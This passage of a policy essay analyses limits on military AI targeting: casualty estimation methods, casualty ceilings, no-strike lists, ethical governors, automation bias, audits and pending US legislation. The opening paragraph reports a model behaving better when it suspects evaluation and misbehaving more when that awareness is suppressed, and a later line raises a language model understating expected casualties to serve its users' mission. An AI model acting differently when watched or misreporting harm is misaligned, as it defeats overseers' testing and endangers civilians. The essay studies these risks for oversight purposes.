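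Passing such a test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's tests, CNAS reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. All 20 models in Chupilkin's study also became less warlike when told about a test. Testers would therefore need to make the scenarios look like ordinary work.

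Someone also has to set the pass mark for these tests. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a confrontation over who decides the legal, ethical and safety limits for AI in war. The limit could be zero for strikes on working hospitals and refugee camps. Counting strikes is not enough for ports and power stations, because they are sometimes lawful targets. Testers could run a scenario in which a port holds ammunition, then remove the ammunition and see whether the model still chooses to bomb the port.

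## Casualty ceilings, protected lists and limits built into software

Armies already limit what their targeting staff may choose. They estimate civilian casualties before a strike, set a ceiling that an officer may not exceed without asking a superior, and list places that nobody may attack. Engineers have proposed writing similar limits into software. But a limit can remove the worst options and still leave officers a reason to pick a harmful one from the rest, as happened when the ceiling of five allowed the strike on the sister's flat.

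### The American estimate, level by level

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains the American method step by step. Some details may have changed since then. According to a 2026 Joint Chiefs syllabus, the current version dates from July 2024, and the course for analysts requires a secret clearance.

An analyst first confirms that somebody has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target, based on how far away a weapon could hurt people or damage buildings. If nothing civilian lies inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and considers a more specific weapon or fuse, which usually shrinks the area.

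| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hazard distance large enough for nearly every conventional American weapon | Nearly any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest hazard distance for guided weapons | Nearly any guided weapon of the type considered |
| 3 | A particular warhead and way of delivering it | That warhead, delivered that way |
| 4 | Civilians are indoors and, for bombs, the warhead explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuse |
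| 5 | The strike may hurt civilians, so the analyst estimates how many | An attack at an hour when the estimate is within the ceiling |

At the first three levels, "low" means that someone standing in the open beyond the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, so people could still get hurt. Some targets, including any that serve both soldiers and civilians, go to level 5 regardless of the distances.

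At level 5, the analyst calculates, for each civilian building or open space affected,

casualties = (affected area / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

Analysts take the number of people from tables for each kind of building in the region, unless they have better information. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings in the inner half of the hazard distance, and 0.25 for buildings only in the outer half. Suppose the house next to a target has two floors of 1,500 square feet each, and half of the house lies within the inner half of the hazard distance. The affected area is 1,500 square feet. If the tables give four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is six casualties at night and three by day.

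Under a ceiling of five, the analyst would mark this target "Day attack only", which would steer the strike away from the hours when the neighbours are asleep at home. Under a ceiling of six, both times are acceptable and the ceiling provides no reason to wait for morning.

The method also requires staff to ask, before estimating casualties, whether a different weapon or way of attacking would reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission. This question directs staff towards the least harmful workable option. The method's levels give them less reason to reduce harm, because an analyst who has reached "low" need not look for anything lower.

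### What the estimate leaves out

The most important omission appears in a footnote, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The casualty estimate covers people near the target and takes the target's own identity as settled. Suppose *r* is the probability that the man under attack really is a fighter, and *H* is the expected number of other civilian deaths. If the strike is sure to kill him, the expected number of civilian deaths is

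*H* + (1 − *r*),

and the expected military value is only *r* times the value of killing a fighter. With *H* at 2 and *r* at 0.5, the strike has an expected civilian toll of 2.5 and half the value. The army would then expect to kill five civilians for each fighter, although the estimate on every file says two.

The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and people whose presence is unpredictable, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It is not required for tank guns or for most guns and rockets fired directly from aircraft. The count excludes voluntary human shields, because the United States treats them as taking part in the fighting. It includes people whom the enemy forces or tricks into staying, and people whose status is unknown. When a target may soon disappear, a soldier or aircrew can make a quick verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "degraded mode".

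Secondary explosions are another exclusion. In March 2017, American forces bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul, Iraq. The trade newspaper Defense Daily reports that, according to the Pentagon's inquiry, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. A better formula for blast damage would not have helped much, because the staff did not know about the civilians or, apparently, the explosives.

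Casualty estimates only partly account for later deaths. Specialists add separate estimates when an attack could release poison or radioactive material or cause a flood. A generous reading of the rules on long-term health hazards might also include disease after the loss of a water plant. But the casualty formula has no term for deaths in a hospital that loses power, or from dirty water weeks later. An officer who compares only the final numbers could choose to strike a power station rather than a barracks with a few civilian cooks, even if the power cut would eventually kill far more people.

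### The rise and removal of the cut-off value

The American military called its casualty ceiling the non-combatant cut-off value. Adams (2017), an American military lawyer, defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties that a given decision-maker may authorise in each strike.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the casualty ceiling had its origin in the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001. A Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car with four other people. Gersten's team had watched him for three days and believed the four were bodyguards. A military lawyer in Florida replied that they could not prove it and stopped the strike. Omar got away. A few months later, American commanders met to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general with a ceiling of six could attack a leader who had four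 unidentified people beside him.

According to Gersten, the casualty ceiling began as a way to settle arguments about associates without finding out who they were. If four deaths were acceptable even assuming all four people were civilians, the general no longer needed to know whether they were. This protects the associates from being called fighters for convenience, but it also removes a reason to identify them.

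The casualty ceiling was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the later campaign against Islamic State, it was zero for most targets, until the United States relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that investigators found a strike in Hatra, Iraq, had violated a ceiling of zero. Because the ceiling applies to forecast casualties, a bad forecast can allow a strike that the rule was supposed to stop.

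The ceiling also did not always restrain an officer who expected to exceed it. Gersten recalled waking Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to request a ceiling of 15, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when he had a strong case. The call at least forced him to explain himself, but if a superior never refuses, the officer can still strike every target he calls about.

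The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a ceiling of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, giving a group such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, replied that lower ceilings had reduced civilian harm because they made the commander's wishes clear. Woods is probably right that a low ceiling makes those wishes clear, but lower ceilings tend to come with other restrictions, and the article has no comparison that separates their effects.

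The critics agreed more about the casualty estimates. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, said that the military had never compared its predictions with the number of people who died, and that his own team had relied on old census figures in 2003. The Pentagon said it was generally impractical to measure how well a single estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, strongly disagreed. Correcting the estimates could also help commanders, since some may be too high, according to another article in Defense Daily. In that case, a better model would let officers approve strikes that they now reject needlessly.

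### Lists of places nobody may attack

A no-strike list removes places from the set of possible targets. American commands list medical, educational, religious, cultural, diplomatic and other civilian sites, and divide them into two categories by sensitivity, with cemeteries in the more sensitive category and civilian power lines in the less sensitive one. Analysts are supposed to map protected sites as accurately as they map targets.

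The list gives an officer no reason to prefer an empty warehouse to a crowded block of flats when neither is on it. Places on the list can also lose their protection. If the enemy stores weapons in a school, a commander may approve an attack on it, though a hospital must first receive a warning and time to comply. If the school still has pupils, it becomes a dual-use target, and the analyst must count the civilians inside. The exception for military use is necessary because an armed group could otherwise make any depot safe by calling it a school. But it also gives staff who want to hit a protected building a reason to look for some military use, much as officers in Gaza reportedly looked for half a floor with a military use.

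The list also depends on accurate records. Under the 2015 instruction, staff should treat a civilian site on a military base as protected unless they have confirmed otherwise, and should use images less than 90 days old, or 180 with a commander's permission. Either rule could have saved the school in Minab if staff had applied it.

American combatant commands also keep lists of restricted targets, which are lawful targets that their forces may attack only under certain conditions. A command might allow attacks on a factory only at night, for instance. In principle, it could restrict attacks on an individual in the same way, so that staff could attack a junior fighter on the road but not at his family's house.

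### Three ways to write the rule

We can compare these devices more exactly by writing down what an officer or a program would maximise under each. For an option *x*, let *V*(*x*) be the probability of success and *H*(*x*) the expected number of civilian deaths.

1. Ceiling: choose the highest *V*(*x*) among options with *H*(*x*) ≤ *c*.
2. Price: choose the highest *V*(*x*) − *pH*(*x*).
3. Least harm: choose the lowest *H*(*x*) among options with *V*(*x*) ≥ *v*.

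Here *c* is the ceiling, *p* the penalty for each expected death, and *v* the lowest acceptable chance of success. Suppose the officer pursuing the rocket commander finds he could also strike when the commander leaves his car at a garage, an option between the road and the flat.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Score if *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
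| Garage | 0.70 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Flat | 0.80 | 5 | 0.55 |

A ceiling of five deaths selects the flat, because deaths within the ceiling don't affect the choice. A penalty of 0.05 per death selects the garage, though it would select the flat if set below 0.025. The least-harm rule also selects the garage if the officer needs a 60% chance of success, because once an option meets that threshold, a higher chance of success doesn't justify more deaths under the rule.

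Each rule has a weakness. The rule that weighs deaths against success requires somebody to set a ratio between them, which the law does not supply, and it allows a sufficiently valuable target to outweigh any number of deaths. The least-harm rule depends on *v*, the required chance of success. An officer who prefers the flat can set *v* at 75%, which leaves the flat as the only candidate. If no other option were sufficient, the rule would select a strike that kills 50 people unless a ceiling or a separate proportionality assessment stopped it.

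Errors in the estimates affect the rules differently. Suppose a strike has a true expected toll of eight, and estimates of it come out as four, eight or twelve with equal probability. They are right on average. Under a ceiling of five, a single estimate wrongly approves the strike one time in three. But if staff can redo the estimate with different sources until one passes, and the errors are independent, three attempts will approve it with probability

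1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70.

Estimates can end up just under a casualty ceiling without anyone lying, if staff keep working on the strikes that fail and stop working on those that pass. A ceiling also gives staff the most reason to understate deaths when an estimate is just above it. With a ceiling of five, lowering an estimate from six to five gets the strike approved, but lowering it further gains nothing. If each expected death instead counts against a strike's score, leaving out any death improves the score slightly. The least-harm rule tends to select options whose harm has been underestimated, so a commander should expect more deaths than the estimate.

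An average can also obscure a small chance of many deaths. A building that is empty nine nights in ten and shelters 50 people on the tenth has an expected toll of five, so all three rules treat it like a house where five people always sleep. An army that wanted to avoid another Mosul could also require, for example, that the chance of killing more than 20 people stay below 1%. Staff would then need a measure of their uncertainty, which a single estimate does not provide.

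A ceiling on expected deaths per strike does not limit the total over a whole war. With a ceiling of five, the rule permits up to 1,000 expected deaths across 200 strikes. If the army lowers the ceiling to two but software lets it carry out 1,000 strikes, the permitted total doubles to 2,000. The price and the least-harm rule do not cap the total either, though each removes some deaths that the ceiling would allow.

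A single budget for all strikes would cap total expected civilian deaths. Suppose a command is allowed seven expected civilian deaths in a week and has three possible strikes, with military values of 10, 6 and 8 and expected deaths of 5, 2 and 8. It would gain the most military value within the budget by carrying out the first two. Any penalty between 1 and 2 units of military value per expected death would lead to the same choice, because a budget works like a penalty that rises as the allowance becomes scarcer. But officers may treat what remains at the end of the week as something to use up, the danger that Schmitt saw in Israel's short-lived daily limit. A strike whose harm is excessive is also unlawful even if it fits within the budget.

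None of the rules works properly if *V* includes harm. Suppose planners add 0.02 to a strike's value for each expected death, as "pressure on the leadership". Under the ceiling, deadlier strikes now score higher until they reach the limit. A penalty of 0.05 per death falls to 0.03. Under the least-harm rule, the addition can affect the choice only by helping an option reach *v*. If *v* is 0.85, the flat now qualifies with a value of 0.90, but only because people are expected to die there.

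The least-harm rule leaves the fewest reasons to choose a harmful option and comes closest to the legal duty to minimise incidental harm. It also needs a ceiling or a human judgement of proportionality, and someone other than the officer who wants the strike should set *v*.

### Software that can stop a strike

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes and demonstrates a prototype program, the governor, that checks a robot's planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Programmers write each rule as a logical statement. If the plan might break a rule, the governor warns the operator and notifies the robot's planning system, which can try again. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that the system would also send military lawyers a message for later review, which he hoped would discourage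 illegal attacks.

A governor like this can block a forbidden plan, but the planner keeps its original objective. If that objective ignores civilians, the planner will search for the highest-scoring attack that the governor accepts, as an officer does under a casualty ceiling. With repeated attempts, a plan may pass because the governor has misjudged it, which is the same problem that repeated estimates raise. The governor also depends on facts that it cannot establish by logic. If the brother-in-law is listed as a fighter in the intelligence file, a governor that follows its rules perfectly will let the robot attack him. A demonstration can show that the rules work as written, but it provides little evidence that the files are right. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

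Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a much narrower "minimally-just" approach, in which people choose the target and the software's only role is to suppress the attack if it recognises something protected. *AI in Weapons* lists protected symbols, protected sites and signals of surrender. Elsewhere, they explain that the constraints would be few and fixed in the code, so the system would have less to interpret than an ethical governor.

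The minimal approach is easier to test. Engineers can show the software thousands of red crosses and white flags, in rain, in smoke and at odd angles, and count how many it misses. They cannot test for "excessive" in the same way, because there are no correct answers to check against. But most civilians carry no symbol. The sister's flat looks like every other flat in the street, so the software would have nothing to recognise. An operator might even take the lack of a warning as a sign that the strike was safe. The minimal approach could prevent some terrible mistakes, but it would not affect the choice between the flat and the road.

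Other tools look for civilians directly. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that combine groups of sensors with analysis of people's behaviour and routines to detect passers-by, and can pause an attack when they do. This would address one of the gaps in the American estimate. The Belfer Center gives no test results, and the value of such warnings depends heavily on how many are false. Suppose unnoticed civilians are present at 100 of 1,000 planned strikes, and a tool detects them at 90 of those but also raises an alarm at 180 of the other 900. Two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Officers in a hurry might learn to dismiss the alarms, as staff reportedly dismissed alerts before the strike on Minab.

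A sensor that detects civilians in order to protect them can also help locate a target. If a tool detects three children and a man in a flat, the children's presence is a reason to call off a strike, but the detection also confirms that the man is at home. Whether the tool protects the children depends on which of these facts the software passes on, and to whom.

There is little research on how people would use such software when judging proportionality. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated the process with equations instead of people. In their invented case, an officer and an AI have an hour to assess a cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defences, and might also cut hospital data links and the systems that guide ships. The simulation tracks the officer's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding,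 the officer's trust and workload, and the AI's authority. The authority *U* changes at the rate

0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*,

where *T* is trust, *S* is shared understanding and *σ* is uncertainty about the surroundings. The starting values are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, which give a rate of 0.18, so the AI gains authority at first. Later trust collapses, the AI loses authority, and the estimated military advantage drops with it. The proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the hour, about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the team should delay, abandon or redesign the attack.

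They regard the result as evidence that the model is useful. It is useful for seeing what their assumptions imply, but it cannot show how real officers would behave. Military advantage in the model partly depends on how much authority the AI has, which is odd because disabling a radar is worth the same to the pilots whether a person or the AI led the planning. A team trying to raise the military advantage score would have a reason to give the software more authority.

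Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely try to build in safeguards for proportionality and that doing so is arguably impossible, so systems risk being optimised for technical performance instead of legal compliance. Their objection is convincing for the final judgement of whether harm is excessive, but it is too broad for parts of the problem that have checkable answers, such as whether a roof is marked with a red cross or how many people entered a building.

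Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a language model might understate expected casualties because an accurate number would get in the way of the mission its users want. An army could reduce this risk by having a separate system estimate the harm without access to the target's value or the casualty ceiling.

### Barring family ties and home alerts

All these limits apply only after somebody has proposed a target. An army could also restrict what its software may use to find targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not recommend this. Their proposals concern accountability, research, purchasing standards and training.

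One possible rule would forbid software to use family ties as evidence that someone is a fighter. It seems to remove an obvious injustice, but deleting the records of who is related to whom could make things worse for relatives. Imagine that 40% of the people who phone the rocket commander every day are his relatives. One in ten of those relatives is a fighter, compared with six in ten of the other callers. A model that knows about the family ties can give the relatives a score of 10%. A model without that information sees only daily calls, and gives everybody the average,

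0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40.

The ban would quadruple the relatives' score because it would remove the record of family ties, the innocent explanation for their calls. Deleting that field may not even remove the information, since shared addresses and surnames reveal most families.

A better rule would let a family tie lower a person's score but never raise it. Developers can build this constraint into some models. Testers could then take a sample of confirmed civilians and check whether fighters' relatives still score higher than the rest. Militaries seldom have such a sample, and collecting one would mean investigating many innocent people. The rule would also miss some fighters, because brothers sometimes join the same armed group. The army could still identify these fighters from evidence of what they do.

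A second rule would forbid alerts that tell officers when a suspect has arrived at his family's home. This would interrupt the process that made home strikes in Gaza so frequent. Unlike a casualty ceiling, it would work even if nobody could count the people inside.

Deptula's argument against a ceiling of zero applies here too. If armies could never attack where civilians were present, he said, their enemies would surround themselves with civilians. A fighter who knew that his home was safe would have a reason to spend more time there. A complete ban would also protect a commander who directs attacks from his living room. The rule could avoid most of these problems by covering only the alert. Officers could still attack a home if they had separate evidence that a man was fighting or commanding from it, and had made a fresh count of the people inside. Junior men asleep in bed would then be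 spared routine strikes, and the army would lose little military advantage if the officers who called them "garbage targets" were right.

Restrictions on software are easy to evade if they ban a feature but not the purpose it serves. If a command banned alerts that tell staff when a target is home, they could ask for an alert when a phone has not moved for three hours after midnight. Assaad and Dorsey describe a related problem in Maven, which was first used to analyse video before its operators found they could use it for targeting. A command could guard against both problems by checking results as well as code, for example by recording what share of its strikes hit homes at night. If that share stayed the same after the ban, the staff would have found another way to wait for people to go home.

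Following relatives to locate a suspect is harder to forbid outright. The sister's phone might lead officers to the flat, but it might also show that the commander is about to leave for the garage, where an attack would endanger fewer people. The rule could allow officers to use her phone to find him, provided they record her as a civilian who is probably present and, if they can reasonably wait, do not attack while she is there.

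## Human review, outside checks and international rules

A limit on targeting software protects civilians only if someone notices when staff bypass it. The officer who approves each target is often best placed to notice. That officer can reject a name or a building, but seldom has any say over the software's threshold, its ranking or the number of targets commanders want. Commanders and lawmakers can change those things, and a company that supplies the software may try to, but they are further from the target files and may not know what the software scores highly.

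### Deference to machine advice

A reviewer can accept bad advice from a computer, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Either mistake can lead to civilian deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner after overruling a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount that case in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) and report one of the few experiments on these errors with a military group. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. The 702 came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

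Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, judging by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues randomized whether the advice was right and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

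In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds when the advice was right.

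The paper's figure for algorithm aversion, about 45% in both groups, is harder to trust because it seems to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who were right from the start. If so, it greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response would show well-calibrated trust, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, if the descriptions were true, but the "extensively tested" adviser in the experiment was no more likely to be right. An officer who hears that a system is 90% accurate could similarly trust it too much if someone has lowered the threshold since the test.

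The experiment also made review easier than it would be in a targeting office. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst working from a ranked list sees the software's answer first. Participants were also under no pressure to find more enemy aircraft. The experiment could not measure what happens when people fail to act because the software gives no warning, which may be what happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

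Better software won't necessarily reduce these errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of them when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 files has little reason to check the next one closely.

Training also has limits, because officers may be following orders that better training would not change. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders who set the procedures. They doubt the reports of 20-second checks on the names Lavender produced and think the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The officers' testimony partly supports this view, since they said the army had told them to treat the results almost as an order.

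### What a reviewer would need to see

Careful checking of each file cannot make up for a bad threshold. The hypothetical district's list had 800 fighters and 990 other people at the higher threshold, and 900 fighters and 2,970 other people at the lower one. Suppose reviewers reject 60% of the people who aren't fighters and mistakenly reject 10% of the fighters.

| | Fighters approved | Others approved | Fighters' share |
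|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 720 | 396 | 65% |
| Lower threshold | 810 | 1,188 | 41% |

The reviewers are equally good in both cases, but after the change most of the people they approve are not fighters. Someone who sees only individual files could work through the second list without noticing the change.

A reviewer could detect this kind of problem with four pieces of information:

- **The threshold**, with the date of the last change and the reason for it. A threshold that fell on the day a commander asked for more targets suggests that the office is filling a quota.
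- **The features that raised the score.** If a man scores highly because he shares an address and a daily phone call with a suspect, the reviewer can ask whether they are brothers.
- **The error rate at the current threshold**, with the checkers' definition of a correct result, which was never clear for Lavender.
- **The rejected alternatives.** An officer who sees only the strike on the sister's flat can say yes or no. One who also sees the garage can ask why anybody prefers the flat.

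Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives several reasons why users cannot question a system's output. Some are technical, as when a model leaves no readable trace of its reasoning. Others are institutional or procedural, such as secrecy, missing paperwork and lack of time. An army could fix many of the institutional and procedural problems without understanding the model any better. For example, the threshold and error rate apply to the whole list of targets, so a reviewer could read them once at the start of a shift.

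Reviewers also need somewhere to take their objections. In June 2026 Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability or its interface "without fear of reprisal". That protection might cover an analyst who thinks the error rate is wrong, but it is less clear that it would cover one who objects to the number of targets a general wants.

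### The American civilian harm plan

People whose success doesn't depend on the number of strikes are better placed to question that number. The Pentagon began creating posts for such people in 2022, after what Just Security calls damning media reports on botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by September 2025. According to ProPublica, specialists in the regional commands would map where civilians were before an attack, and reports of harm would lead to an assessment or investigation. The plan also called for red teams, independent groups that challenge the assumptions behind an operation, including the identification of its targets.

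The Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. Its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that by February 2025 it had mostly completed seven and partly completed the other four. Progress had been slow even before the new administration took over. Offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Senior officials then proposed shrinking or abolishing much of the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but by then staff had left and the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian harm.

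Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth had asked commanders for their views on three options: cutting 65% of the programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or abolishing the programme. Nine commands chose the 65% cut, the smallest reduction offered, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that losing its team would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

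| Staff | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 | about two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 |

The figures for the centre, which trains staff and studies civilian harm, come from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The article puts Central Command's original team at 10 people, not 16, but also reports that one remained.

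Some senators have asked whether these cuts contributed to the deaths in Minab. Mistaking a school for a military site is the kind of error Central Command had warned about. But the outdated record had also gone uncorrected in the years when the programme was growing, so a full team might not have found it.

The remaining staff at the centre have developed an AI assistant that analyses data on the civilian surroundings of an operation. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut assessment time by 97%. This could help an overstretched team, but the figure is another measure of speed, and The Intercept does not report how many civilians the faster assessments missed.

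Losing the database may do more lasting damage, because the Pentagon needs records of harm to check whether its casualty estimates are accurate. In May, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there.

Federal law still requires the Pentagon to follow a civilian casualty policy and to run the centre. The DoD Inspector General recommended a plan to ensure that it does, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed. Defense One reports that Elbridge Colby, who holds that post, had proposed in April to restore 70 full-time jobs. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting on civilian protection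 at NATO's headquarters, held by a group it had co-founded.

### Strike records, audits and stop rules

Central Command has said it has no way of knowing whether AI helped select a particular target in Iraq. Kelly's bill would address this by requiring records of target-selection data, the system's decision logic and the human operators' actions. The records would have to be good enough to allow a later review of an attack. If they included the threshold and the time spent on each file, a reviewer could also see how the office was working.

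An auditor would not have to read every file. Suppose 5% of approved files contain no sign that anybody opened the underlying evidence. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The sample can be this small whether there were 1,000 strikes or 13,500. The auditor, not the targeting office, should draw the sample and a second one from rejected targets. If the office almost never rejects a target, its reviewers probably have little effect.

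Kelly's bill would also set up a repository of incidents, modelled on the systems airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. It would include cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed. Near misses are useful because they reveal a fault before anyone dies. But comparing targets with the commander's intent doesn't check the intent itself. If a commander wants 5,000 targets and the software supplies that many, but weak ones, the system has done what the commander intended, and staff may see nothing to report.

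Hudson proposes a stop rule based on a practice in software engineering. When an online service fails more often than its engineers have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new features until they fix it. Under Hudson's rule, the targeting system would be suspended in comparable missions if there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent review and a public explanation would follow. Hudson notes that the ICRC has made a less automatic recommendation, which is to hold reviews after operations and to re-test or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

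A stop rule would give commands a reason not to look for civilian deaths, or not to record that they had used AI. Congress could weaken that incentive by accepting evidence from outside groups and presuming that a strike used AI unless the records show otherwise. Suspending a whole system could also do harm if staff went back to using spreadsheets that differ between headquarters. After Minab, pausing attacks on fixed sites with outdated records would have addressed the known fault more directly than switching off Maven.

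### The defence bill before Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar requirements into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the military would have to record how targets are selected, give operators a way to intervene and keep a repository of incidents. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In the draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

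The House committee's version deals more directly with decision-support systems. The Pentagon's current directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The House text would require the department to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He is concerned that nobody can readily follow how an AI reached its plan, whereas a group of planners with different expertise has built-in checks. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the rules as the software improves.

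The House language is clearer about which systems it covers, and the Senate language is clearer about what the Pentagon must do. Either could leave a gap if Congress adopted it alone. The House's guidelines for decision-support systems might contain nothing useful, and the Pentagon might apply the Senate's requirements mainly to autonomous weapons. Kelly's original bill, for example, required certification before use only for weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision, so Maven would not have needed a certificate.

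Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong AI rules. The bill's provisions will not bind the Pentagon unless both chambers agree on the text and it becomes law.

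### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military used with Maven, asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier it considers a danger to security.

Courts have disagreed about the designations, which the government made under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in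 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

There are good reasons to let a company set limits. It may know better than its customer how its model fails, and a contract can take effect while Congress is still debating. Sellers are also normally free to refuse work they consider dangerous. But voters can remove a government that fights a war badly, and they can't remove a software company's board. An army also has reason to worry that a supplier could change a model during an operation. And a company may be unable to tell whether its customer is respecting the limits, as Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude's role in Iran suggests.

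Anthropic's two conditions would probably not have prevented Claude's reported use in that war, even if the Pentagon had accepted them. People approved the strikes, and the surveillance was not of Americans. The conditions did not address which targets a decision-support system should rank highly or how much weight it should give to civilians.

The Senate committee's draft would put similar limits into law. It would prohibit using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and using AI to monitor, track or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Such limits are better set in law than in a contract, because they would apply to every supplier and nobody could object that a private company was making military policy.

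### The Geneva exchanges and the rules that bind

International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. A system such as Lavender or Maven largely falls outside these talks if a person approves each target, even if that person spends only seconds on the decision. In June 2026, the United Nations held informal exchanges in Geneva on the wider subject of AI in the military domain. The General Assembly had called for these exchanges in a resolution the previous December.

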